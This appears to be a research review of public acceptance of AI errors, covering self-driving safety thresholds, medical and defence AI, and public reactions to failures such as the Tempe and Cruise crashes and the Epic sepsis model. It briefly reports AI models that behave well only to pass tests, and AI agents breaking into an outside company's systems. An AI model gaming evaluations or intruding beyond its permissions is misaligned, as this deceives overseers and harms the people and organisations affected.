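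More trust would raise this user's score to at most 80 and lead the user to accept more wrong answers, while less trust would lower the score. To score higher than the system, the user must tell correct answers from wrong ones. A user who accepted 76 of the correct answers and only six of the wrong ones would score 90.

People in these experiments reacted to whether they noticed errors, and didn't judge the system's accuracy very well. *Algorithm Aversion* showed participants the correct answer after every forecast, so they saw every miss, and they abandoned a good model. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues without feedback, people couldn't see the misses and stayed with a very inaccurate model. Whether people notice errors depends on the task at least as much as on the system. A driver soon finds out that a navigation app has chosen a slow road, but an official who turns down a benefits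 claim on the advice of a risk score may never learn that the claim was honest.

The visibility of an AI's errors does not fully explain how people react to them. Robinette's participants had seen the robot fail, and Schultze and Darrah's had enough information to see that the algorithm was imperfect. Time pressure, the lack of an alternative and the option of taking only part of the advice all seem to make people more likely to rely on the machine despite its errors.

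### What small stakes leave out

Most of these participants risked very little. The business school bets were worth up to $10, the airline bets $1 and each diagram 50 cents. The national security professionals competed for a raffle ticket for an iPad. Awad's and Longoni's participants risked nothing, since they only read about other people's misfortunes. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* distinguishes such bystanders from people who must decide whether to follow advice, and the two groups may not react alike.

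It is unclear whether higher stakes would make people check an AI system's output more or less carefully. A doctor who could kill a patient might check an AI system's dose more carefully than a student checks a guess about airline passengers, but the doctor might also have forty patients waiting and little time to check. Fike and colleagues note that several of the studies they reviewed only described a risk to participants instead of exposing them to one. In one of these studies, describing the stakes as high lowered trust in AI relative to trust in a human, but it affected what people said more than what they did.

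The experiments, some with only five conversations or 15 forecasts, are also too short to reproduce the complacency that pilots and plant operators develop when a system works well for a year before it fails. Laboratory feedback is unusually prompt and clear, while many errors at work surface late or not at all, so experiments like the airline study may exaggerate how often aversion occurs at work. Researchers could run longer studies with professionals and realistic workloads, using flight simulators or past medical cases, but they cannot let a wrong dose reach a patient to test whether the doctor objects.

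## How safe AI must be before people accept it in driving, medicine and defence

Researchers cannot expose people to lethal AI errors, but they can ask how rare such errors must be before people would accept a system. This is easiest to ask about driving, because governments count road deaths and a self-driving car does the same job as a human driver. In medicine and defence, researchers mostly ask how much of a decision people would leave to a machine.

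### Deriving a threshold for self-driving cars

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. One group judged traffic risks from human drivers and the other judged the same risks from self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. They compared the two groups to work out how many times safer a self-driving car should be, and did not ask anyone this directly.

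Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, set out the calculation and repeated the survey in South Korea. For each group they fitted a line relating the share of people who accept a risk to the natural logarithm of the yearly death rate, *f*. The Chinese lines are

human drivers: share = −0.535 − 0.079 × ln(*f*)

self-driving cars: share = −0.539 − 0.072 × ln(*f*).

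To find the death rate that half of the group would accept, set the share to 0.5 and solve for *f*:

human drivers: ln(*f*) = −1.035 / 0.079 = −13.1, so *f* is about 2 per million

self-driving cars: ln(*f*) = −1.039 / 0.072 = −14.4, so *f* is about 0.5 per million.

Self-driving cars therefore have to be about four times as safe to win the same level of acceptance. The answer changes with the share of people who have to agree:

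| Share accepting the risk of death | Times safer, China | Times safer, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.7 |

The well-known result that people want self-driving cars to be "four to five times as safe" comes from the middle of this range. A government that wanted 80% of people to accept the cars would need to meet a much higher figure, but that figure is less certain because it is extrapolated. The lowest risk that respondents rated was one in 10 million, and the fitted line puts the risk that 80% of Chinese respondents would accept from self-driving cars below one in 100 million. For injuries, the average multiple was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

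The death rates are harder to take literally. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted about two deaths per million from human drivers, but the World Health Organization estimated the actual rate at 188 per million. These people use the roads anyway, so calling a risk "hard to accept" doesn't mean refusing to take it. The ratio between the groups is more informative, because both groups were presumably equally idealistic in their answers. Liu, Wang and Vincent nevertheless use the gap between the answers and real traffic to propose a further, "broadly acceptable" standard, which would require self-driving cars to be dozens to hundreds of times safer than current traffic.

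In an interview about the original survey, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey. The South Korean survey partly addresses this limitation, but its interviewers recruited people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and neither survey's sample represents a whole country.

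### Lower trust at the same level of safety

Liu, Wang and Vincent then studied why people hold human drivers and self-driving cars to different standards. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a trip either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, and told both groups that the driver or car was as safe as the average human driver. On ten-point scales, students trusted the self-driving car less (5.4 against 6.4), felt more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0) and found the risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). In a statistical analysis, lower trust, but not fear, accounted for the difference in acceptance. A similar study of 273 South Korean students found the same for acceptance of the risk, but fear mattered more than trust in whether students said they would ride.

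This suggests that people judge whether a risk is acceptable separately from whether they would get into the car. The evidence is correlational because the researchers measured trust and fear instead of changing them. A student who rates trust low may simply not believe the stated safety record.

In a further study, 120 South Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risks as readily as the earlier group had accepted those of a human taxi driver (4.6 in both cases), although they still felt more fear. The researchers take this as support for the four-to-five figure, but the support is weak because they tested only one level of extra safety. A taxi three times as safe might have been accepted just as readily.

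### Drivers who think they are better than average

In a 2021 paper also titled *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan propose that people demand very safe cars partly because they overrate their own driving. Someone who believes they are an excellent driver would expect to gain little from a car that drives slightly better than average.

Researchers surveyed 1,745 Americans and asked roughly half of them how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one. The rest answered the same question about a human driver working for a ride-sharing company. "50% safer" meant half as many accidents, or twice as safe, so the figure from China of four to five times as safe corresponds to 75–80% fewer accidents. Only 11% of those asked about self-driving cars would ride in one that was 10% safer than average. The median respondent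 thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving higher also demanded more safety from the car.

Most drivers can be right that they are safer than average, because a few reckless drivers can raise the average number of crashes. Suppose that, over many years, 90 out of 100 drivers have one crash each and the other ten have 11 each. That makes 200 crashes, an average of two per driver, so 90 of the drivers are safer than average. If everyone drove like those 90, there would be half as many crashes. A self-driving car 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes, nearly twice as many as a careful driver. It would have to be twice as safe as average to match the careful driver.

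A second survey, of 896 people, avoids this problem by asking what percentage of US drivers they are safer than. The median answer was 76%. It would be about 50% if people rated themselves accurately, so they do overrate themselves. The question about the car was more confusing, because it explained "50% safer" as half the risk of death but then asked what percentage of drivers the car would have to be safer than.

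In their third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether this overconfidence causes the demand for safety. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly think themselves better than average. The warning lowered participants' ratings of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety they demanded from a human driver, but not from a self-driving car. Overconfidence therefore predicts high standards for self-driving cars but doesn't seem to cause them. Some people may choose high numbers on any 100-point slider, which would produce the correlation by itself.

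However, a few people in the second survey (19) would have ridden in a self-driving car that was among the very worst drivers in the country, while only one person would have accepted a human driver that bad.

### Newer evidence from Britain

Britain has had to turn these attitudes into a rule. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a representative survey of 1,000 people from December 2024 that used this benchmark:

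| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Willingness to use a self-driving vehicle rises most between "slightly less safe" and "equally safe", so many people seem to treat human performance as a minimum. But more than half would use a vehicle that was only slightly safer, which makes the British look less demanding than the Chinese and South Korean samples. The questions differed, though. The British one used a careful driver as the benchmark, which is a higher standard than an average driver, and "slightly safer" is easier to picture than a death rate of one in 10 million. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the vehicles widely was almost twice as high if this would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as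 it was if the number would stay the same.

Most people also underestimate how many people are hurt on the roads. About 29,700 people died or suffered serious injuries on British roads in 2023, but the average guess was 11,400. Self-driving vehicles would have to be 2.6 times as safe as today's drivers to reduce casualties to the number people already assume. This underestimate may explain some of the demand for extra safety, although nobody has tested this directly.

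The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) draws on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard for automated cars. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average, though many found the phrase vague. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and rarely in terms of casualty figures. One group of non-drivers compared automated cars to surgeons and wanted them to exceed human standards. A participant at another workshop thought the cars deserved the "leniency" that human drivers get after an accident.

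The workshops can't show how common these opinions are in Britain. The organisers also presented the benchmark on a graph, well above the average driver, and this may have led some participants to support it.

Acceptance also differs between vehicles with much the same technology. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* found that American drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways between 2019 and 2025, but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. Malfunction was their most common concern at every level of automation. A malfunction may seem easier to contain on a train because it runs on its own track.

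### Medicine: advice or decision

Patients care about who makes a medical decision as well as how accurate it is. In one experiment in Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge's *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), students could sign up for a free stress assessment. About 40% did so when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with about 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. In other experiments, differences in accuracy influenced people less when the provider was automated.

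The researchers attribute this resistance to *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that a machine will treat a patient as a standard case and overlook what is unusual about them. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual than others. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. These are experimental results, so they are better evidence than a survey in which people say they want a doctor in charge.

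The worry is sometimes justified. Suppose an AI system misdiagnoses 5% of patients and a doctor 8%. The system's error rate could be 3% for the 90% of patients who resemble its training data and 23% for the rest. The second group would be much better off with the doctor, but the first would do better with the AI, including anyone in it who merely feels unusual. Patients can't tell from a single accuracy figure which group they belong to, so they have some reason to discount it.

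*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) surveyed nearly 14,000 patients in 43 countries. A majority (58%) had a positive view of AI in healthcare, but 73% preferred a doctor to lead the decision, and 70% preferred AI that can explain itself, even if this made the result slightly less accurate. Patients in poor health were more negative about AI, so surveys of healthy volunteers may not reflect patients' views. The trade-off between explanation and accuracy was hypothetical, however, and "slightly" doesn't specify how much accuracy patients would give up.

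This seems to conflict with the driving studies, in which people want a machine to be several times safer than a human. The findings are consistent if people treat extra safety as compensation for losing the human. A passenger in a car with no steering wheel has no human to turn to, while a patient can have both the doctor and the software and may not see why they should choose.

Keeping a doctor involved protects patients only if the doctor can spot the AI's mistakes. At a 2024 workshop, reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University expected people and AI together to do better than fully autonomous systems. But he feared that people would check AI less closely as it became more accurate. Patients may therefore get less protection from the arrangement they find most acceptable as the software improves,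 without seeing any change.

Doctors also have conditions for accepting AI. Bates argued that AI will bring few benefits unless frontline staff accept it, and that the medical facts it invents raise the question of who is legally accountable. He also noted that patients could be told about AI in their care but could not opt out of it. Continuing with treatment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a patient accepts the AI.

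### Defence: identifying targets and choosing them

The distinction between advice and decision also matters in war. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

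Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could be worse than none, because it might move them from caution to overconfidence. However, the researchers measured people's experience of AI rather than assigning it, so people who already liked AI may have chosen to learn about it. The participants were also members of the public who faced no real decision about shooting down aircraft.

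Weapons that select and attack targets on their own meet more resistance. In a late-2020 Ipsos poll in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed using them. But Horowitz found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and to use them when this would protect American troops.

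A rival's use of AI can give people a reason to accept it in defence, but it gives passengers and patients no such reason. Polls in the country that owns the weapons measure acceptance among people who are unlikely to be hit by them. Civilians near the target would presumably set a higher standard, but they have no way to refuse the weapons' use.

### Industrial control: little data on operators

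Evidence on operators and engineers is much thinner. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on fields such as energy, aviation and healthcare. It identified seven factors that affect how people work with AI, including users' attitudes, mismatched expectations, the perceived accuracy of the output and how well users understand it. AI most often assisted human decisions. But the studies mainly measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, which are a poor guide to what operators do in an emergency.

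In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) analysed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. They found that using AI in infrastructure to detect faults and predict when equipment needs maintenance often measurably improves safety but also brings new harms. These benefits and harms may fall on different people. For example, robots can take over dangerous tasks, but studies in China, the United States and Germany link exposure to robots with depression and substance abuse among workers.

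Coldicutt and colleagues also doubt that anyone can give reliable assurance for general-purpose models in critical infrastructure, because the models' outputs are hard to reproduce and some can behave well only to pass a test. An engineer signing off a chemical plant's controls may find this a bigger obstacle than the average error rate. Engineers can plan for a valve that fails once in a million operations, but not for software whose failure rate they don't trust.

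Neither review gives a figure for how safe operators want AI to be. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist Cristina Banks said that when employers don't consult workers, those who are uncomfortable with a tool may disengage, undermine the organisation or leave. She recommended involving workers early in the design, which would also let researchers ask them what they would accept.

### Which conditions change acceptance

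People in these fields ask for several of the same things, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Condition | Who asks for it | Evidence that it changes acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | Hospital patients | Experimental: resistance to medical AI disappeared when it only advised a doctor |
| Care fits the individual | Patients who feel unusual | Experimental: a description of the care as personalised removed the resistance |
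| Safety well above human level | Road users | Ratings of imaginary trips, partly across separate samples |
| An explanation | Hospital patients | Stated preference |
| Independent checks and clear accountability | Road users, doctors | Stated preference |
| A choice to refuse | Raised on behalf of patients | Not tested in these studies |

The evidence consistently suggests that people want independent safety checks. Participants in the British workshops put most trust in independent certification and real-world safety data, and explicitly distrusted information from manufacturers. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that over half of the British public want an independent regulator or government body to oversee automated vehicles, while 30% trust manufacturers to assess themselves. If lower trust makes people reject an equally safe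 car, as Liu, Wang and Vincent found, verification by an inspector people believe might increase acceptance as much as making the car safer. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same safety record and changing only who had verified it.

People may also accept AI more readily when they can refuse it, since participants in the forecasting experiments used an imperfect model far more often when they could adjust its answers slightly. But patients can refuse an AI diagnosis more easily than pedestrians can avoid driverless cars.

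First-hand experience may also increase acceptance. Cities Today reports that the share of participants who agreed that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68% to 84% after live trials in London. The participants had chosen to take part, two staff members accompanied them, and there was no comparison group.

### Is it a mistake to demand more than human safety?

Researchers who regard high standards as a bias argue that if a machine kills fewer people than the humans it replaces, every year of delay means more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves, at the research organisation RAND, estimated that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are 90% safer, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Early use would also produce the data that engineers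 need to improve the cars.

Some preferences look like errors. Shariff and colleagues describe research by Koehler and Gershoff on *betrayal aversion*, a strong dislike of harm from things that are supposed to protect us. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If the harms are equally bad, they chose nearly twice the risk. People who reject a safer car because software would cause its rare crashes may be making the same error.

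But the RAND argument depends on people using the cars, as Liu, Wang and Vincent point out. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and that cars that are 10% safer could take over a tenth of the driving now. They would save ten lives a year, so waiting five years would lose 50. Later, when the cars are 80% safer, each tenth of the driving they take over would save 80 lives a year. If early crashes frighten enough people to lower the cars' later share by a tenth of all driving, the early start would lose more lives in one year than it saved in five. If early crashes have no such effect, waiting only loses lives. So the disagreement is largely about how people will react to accidents, which hypothetical surveys can't settle.

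People also have good reasons to want AI to perform better than the average human. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be less safe in an automated car that only matched it. Cyclists and pedestrians may see this differently. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research in which they viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did, and criticises most studies for measuring how risky the machines seem but not how risky human drivers seem. Cyclists share the road with all drivers, including drunk ones, so they could sensibly accept a lower safety threshold than a careful driver would.

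The safety figure is also uncertain. Participants in these studies are told a car's accident rate, but in practice the figure comes from a company. Another RAND estimate, cited by Shariff and colleagues, is that showing a car is slightly safer than human drivers could take billions of miles of driving. Without that much evidence, a car that its maker calls 10% safer could easily be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. A large margin protects the public against mistaken or inflated claims. It also allows for software defects, which can affect a whole fleet at once, as the Tempe investigation showed.

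In the Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to a call for evidence, several respondents pointed out that rail and aviation face stricter scrutiny than human drivers do. They argued that comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers could lock in an unambitious standard. On this view, people tolerate a death toll from driving that they would never accept from an airline.

In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, Britain's Department for Transport proposed an intermediate standard, under which automated vehicles would have to be as safe as careful and competent drivers. It rejected a higher standard because nobody has defined or measured one, and because extra requirements could make British rules differ from draft international ones and delay the safety benefits.

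The consultation also cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That makes them six to seven times as safe on this measure, well above the multiples the Chinese and South Korean respondents implied for injuries. The research covers only one company in places where it chose to operate, and the mileage is too small to establish a rate for deaths, but it weakens the claim that the public is asking for something unrealistic.

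It is reasonable to require self-driving cars to be somewhat safer than the average driver, even if some people want this because they overrate their own driving. How many times safer is much less certain, and Liu, Wang and Vincent say that their model is not meant for immediate use in regulation. A regulator's decision also differs from a passenger's. The regulator can allow a car that many people would decline to ride in, but people outside the car can't opt out of the risk it poses to them.

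## What people do after AI failures become public

After a machine makes a deadly error, researchers can compare public opinion before and after it, or count how many people kept using the system, rather than only asking people in surveys how they would react.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose 63% of drivers fear self-driving cars in December, one kills someone in March, and 73% fear them in April. We can't tell from these figures whether the death caused the ten-percentage-point rise, because nobody can observe what April's figure would have been without it. Opinion may already have been changing, other alarming news may have come out in the same weeks, and two samples of the same population differ a little by chance.

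A long series of polls helps researchers judge whether an AI failure changed public opinion, because it shows how much answers vary when nothing dramatic happens. A comparison topic also helps. If fear of self-driving cars rises after a crash and fear of automated trains does not, people have probably not just become more afraid of machines in general. The tightest design is possible only when an accident happens in the middle of a survey. Researchers can then compare people who answered in the days before it with people who answered in the days after. That leaves little time for other news to affect the answers, though it can't show how long the effect lasts.

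Usage records show behaviour directly, but they also depend on how widely a service is available. A taxi company that loses half its customers in one city can still report more rides if it has just opened in four others.

### The driving fear survey

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) and *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) give the figures from before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018. *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reports the first survey after the crash. Later figures come from *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, Kelley Blue Book's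 *Survey* and KQAK's *AAA*.

| Wave | Afraid to ride | Would trust the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018, after the Tempe crash | 73% | |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023, before the Cruise accident | 68% | 9% |
| 2024, after the Cruise accident | | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

The ten-point rise in 2018 is probably not due to chance. The 2025 wave included 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the other waves were about as precise, the margin of error for the difference between two waves is √(4.4² + 4.4²), or about 6 points.

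It is harder to attribute the rise to the Tempe crash. A Tesla driver died in a crash in California in the same month, so at best the comparison measures the effect of that month's bad news as a whole. Fear also fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023, without any comparable event to explain either change. The Tempe crash probably did frighten people, since the rise came straight after a steep fall, but a ten-point change is fairly ordinary for this survey.

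According to AAA, millennials reacted most, with the share who were afraid rising from 49% to 64%. This increase is less certain than the overall rise because a group a quarter the size of the sample has twice the margin of error, and because AAA singled out the generation with the largest change.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Fear fell from 71% in early 2019 to 55% by 2022. But the reports on recent waves include a large group of people who are unsure (26% in 2025), and the reports on early waves don't. If AAA added that answer later, part of the decline is an artefact, because some people who would once have said they were afraid now say they are unsure.

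The AAA Foundation found that comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025, but AAA's fear figures suggest the opposite, which is another reason for suspicion. Part of the difference may be that the foundation surveys only drivers who know something about vehicle automation. Comfort with automated trains and trust in systems that assist a human driver both rose over the same period, so a general dislike of automation can't explain the growing discomfort with robotaxis. Crashes might explain it, but so might the arrival of real robotaxis on the streets.

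Trust was 9% in the yearly AAA polls just before and just after the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. However, trust had little room to fall, and yearly polls would miss a rise in fear that lasted only two months.

### Robotaxi rides after the Cruise accident

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Usage records therefore can't show whether Cruise's customers would have stayed, only whether people avoided its competitors, as the social amplification framework would predict.

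Waymo, the largest of them, went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling every six to seven months on average (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By the end of October 2026, it was operating in 15 US cities, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026).

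Much of this growth came from new places. Oh lists seven recent additions, including Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Figures for California alone are a better test, though the service area there has grown too. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's regulator to show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month so far, after a sluggish summer. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so rides are a better measure of public use than the mileage companies often quote.

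These numbers rule out a lasting collapse in demand for robotaxis, but not a smaller or shorter drop, because the weekly series begins seven months after the accident. Waymo also had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so it could have replaced any customers who left. Daily rides per available car in San Francisco, for the weeks before and after 2 October 2023, would be much better evidence than any national total.

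### General opinion in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into an outside company's systems. In March, before the break-in, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In late September, after it, the figures were 53% and 34%, which the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as "little changed".

The March poll reached 1,397 people. If September's was about as large, the two results would have to differ by around four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The polls could therefore have missed a small rise in alarm, but they would have shown a jump like the one after Tempe.

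Pew's measure of concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, even though many AI failures reached the news in those three years. Perhaps people had already made up their minds. But the overall figure can stay steady while opinion shifts within groups, as when concern rose among young adults and fell among those aged 50 to 64.

Another possibility is that few people had heard about the break-in. Quinnipiac's release mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but pollsters follow the news more closely than most respondents do. Pollsters could check by asking respondents whether they know of the event and comparing those who do with those who don't. The comparison would be flawed because people who follow AI news probably had different opinions to begin with.

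The most likely explanation seems to be that the question was too broad. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals could read about the break-in, decide that autonomous agents are dangerous, and still give the same answer about day-to-day life. A narrower question might have detected that change. For example, Quinnipiac asked in September whether autonomous agents or human misuse of AI worried people more, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison. It also gives no earlier figure for trust in the leaders of AI companies, whom 45% did not trust at all. Both questions would be worth asking again after the next such event.

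Some narrower opinions have changed. More Americans expect AI to cause job losses than did in 2024, and Democrats, once less concerned about AI than Republicans, are now more concerned. These changes took years, and their timing doesn't link them to any particular failure.

### Alert overrides and the sepsis model

Hospitals keep unusually good records of whether people act on software warnings, because the software logs each alert and the clinician's response. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed such records and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Most of these alerts came from fixed rules rather than systems that learn from data, but hospitals display AI warnings in much the same way.

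A high override rate is easy to mistake for distrust. The history of one sepsis model shows why. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a company that sells health-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. For every 1,000 stays, the results were roughly these:

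| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Model gave no alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct. A clinician who acted on every true alert and dismissed every false one would therefore have overridden about 88% of them. A clinician who trusted the model completely would have had a far lower override rate but treated many patients for a condition they did not have. To judge clinicians' reliance on a model, researchers need to know which overrides were right. In a 2014 study of medication alerts by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians had overridden about half the alerts, and reviewers judged only about half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate.

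The sepsis model's history is less well documented than its accuracy. The University of Michigan's hospital had switched it off in April 2020, over a year before the study came out, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused many false alerts. Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an old version, and a hospital with a newer one has to test it on its own records.

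There seems to be no public count of how many hospitals dropped the model, kept it or moved to the new version. If the researchers had not published, patients and many doctors elsewhere would have had little way to find out how the model performed. Yet false alerts bothered staff enough to prompt the best-documented withdrawal, which did not need a publication.

### How companies and authorities respond

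Popchanovska and colleagues looked for the same kind of information across all types of AI. They took 9,705 entries from three incident archives and had a language model extract and classify any response the press had reported. The model found a response in 71% of the entries. The table gives the share of those entries that mention each kind of response. An entry can mention several kinds, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest share among the three archives.

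| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police, a regulator or a government | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on selling the system | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance by the party responsible | 3.3–4.4% |

News reports mention courts and authorities more often than restrictions on the system, partly because software fixes, unlike lawsuits, usually go unreported. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for denial is probably too low, because a company's silence seldom leads to an article.

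The study also used only the first article linked to each incident. Early articles contain announcements and the opening of investigations, but they would usually miss a product recall six months later or a quiet decision to drop a product. The classification records what a company said it would do, but not whether it did so or whether that helped. Assigning the categories also takes judgement, and two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them. The table is best read as a rough guide to what the public hears after a failure.

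Use of an AI system can change after a failure for reasons unrelated to users' opinions. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in the country, while maintaining that it complied with the law, and restored the service that spring after correcting several of the violations. Usage records for Italy would show a sudden collapse and then a recovery, but neither would be evidence of whether Italians had lost trust in the chatbot.

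### Who decides whether AI stays in use

In the cases above where a system stopped running, someone other than its users made the decision. A regulator and the company's owner ended Cruise's service, a hospital turned off the sepsis alerts, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy because of an official order. Users can refuse a product they choose for themselves, such as a taxi ride, but they have much less say over one that an employer, hospital or government has bought.

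Investors have a large say in whether robotaxi services keep running. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Not all of that loss is Waymo's, because the division has other businesses. 商傳媒 reports that Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October to expand further. With that much money, a company can keep its cars on the street through a period of public alarm that would bankrupt a company that depended on fares. But its owner can also lose patience and close it down while its rides are popular.

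There is little public evidence that insurers have acted as a check, although they have a reason to, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. According to Fox 4's *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* (2026), Texas requires driverless vehicles to carry liability cover but accepts self-insurance. A company rich enough to insure itself therefore doesn't have to persuade an outside insurer that its cars are safe. Residents of Austin have filed dozens of complaints about Waymo's cars stalling, speeding, crashing and illegally passing school buses. Most of the people at risk from a car that passes a school bus are not its customers, so they cannot reduce the risk by choosing a different taxi.

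Public opinion can still influence decision-makers through politics. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, TBD National Center's early 2026 survey of 8,567 American adults, found that three in four thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. These views may affect how regulators respond to the next accident, even if they never change how many rides people take.

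### How far stated fear predicts use

Fear does help predict which individuals will use a driverless car. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from experience and some from nervous people staying away, but a single survey can't separate the two. Most people who had taken a ride did not describe themselves as very comfortable with the idea, so people can feel quite uneasy and still ride.

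The 5% figure may be too high. It would mean about 13 million adults, at a time when Waymo had provided just over 20 million rides in total. That is an average of one and a half rides each, which is low for a service with regular customers. Shared rides and other operators could explain part of this, but some respondents may have counted a ride in a friend's Tesla. When a behaviour is this rare, a few mistaken answers can considerably inflate the estimate.

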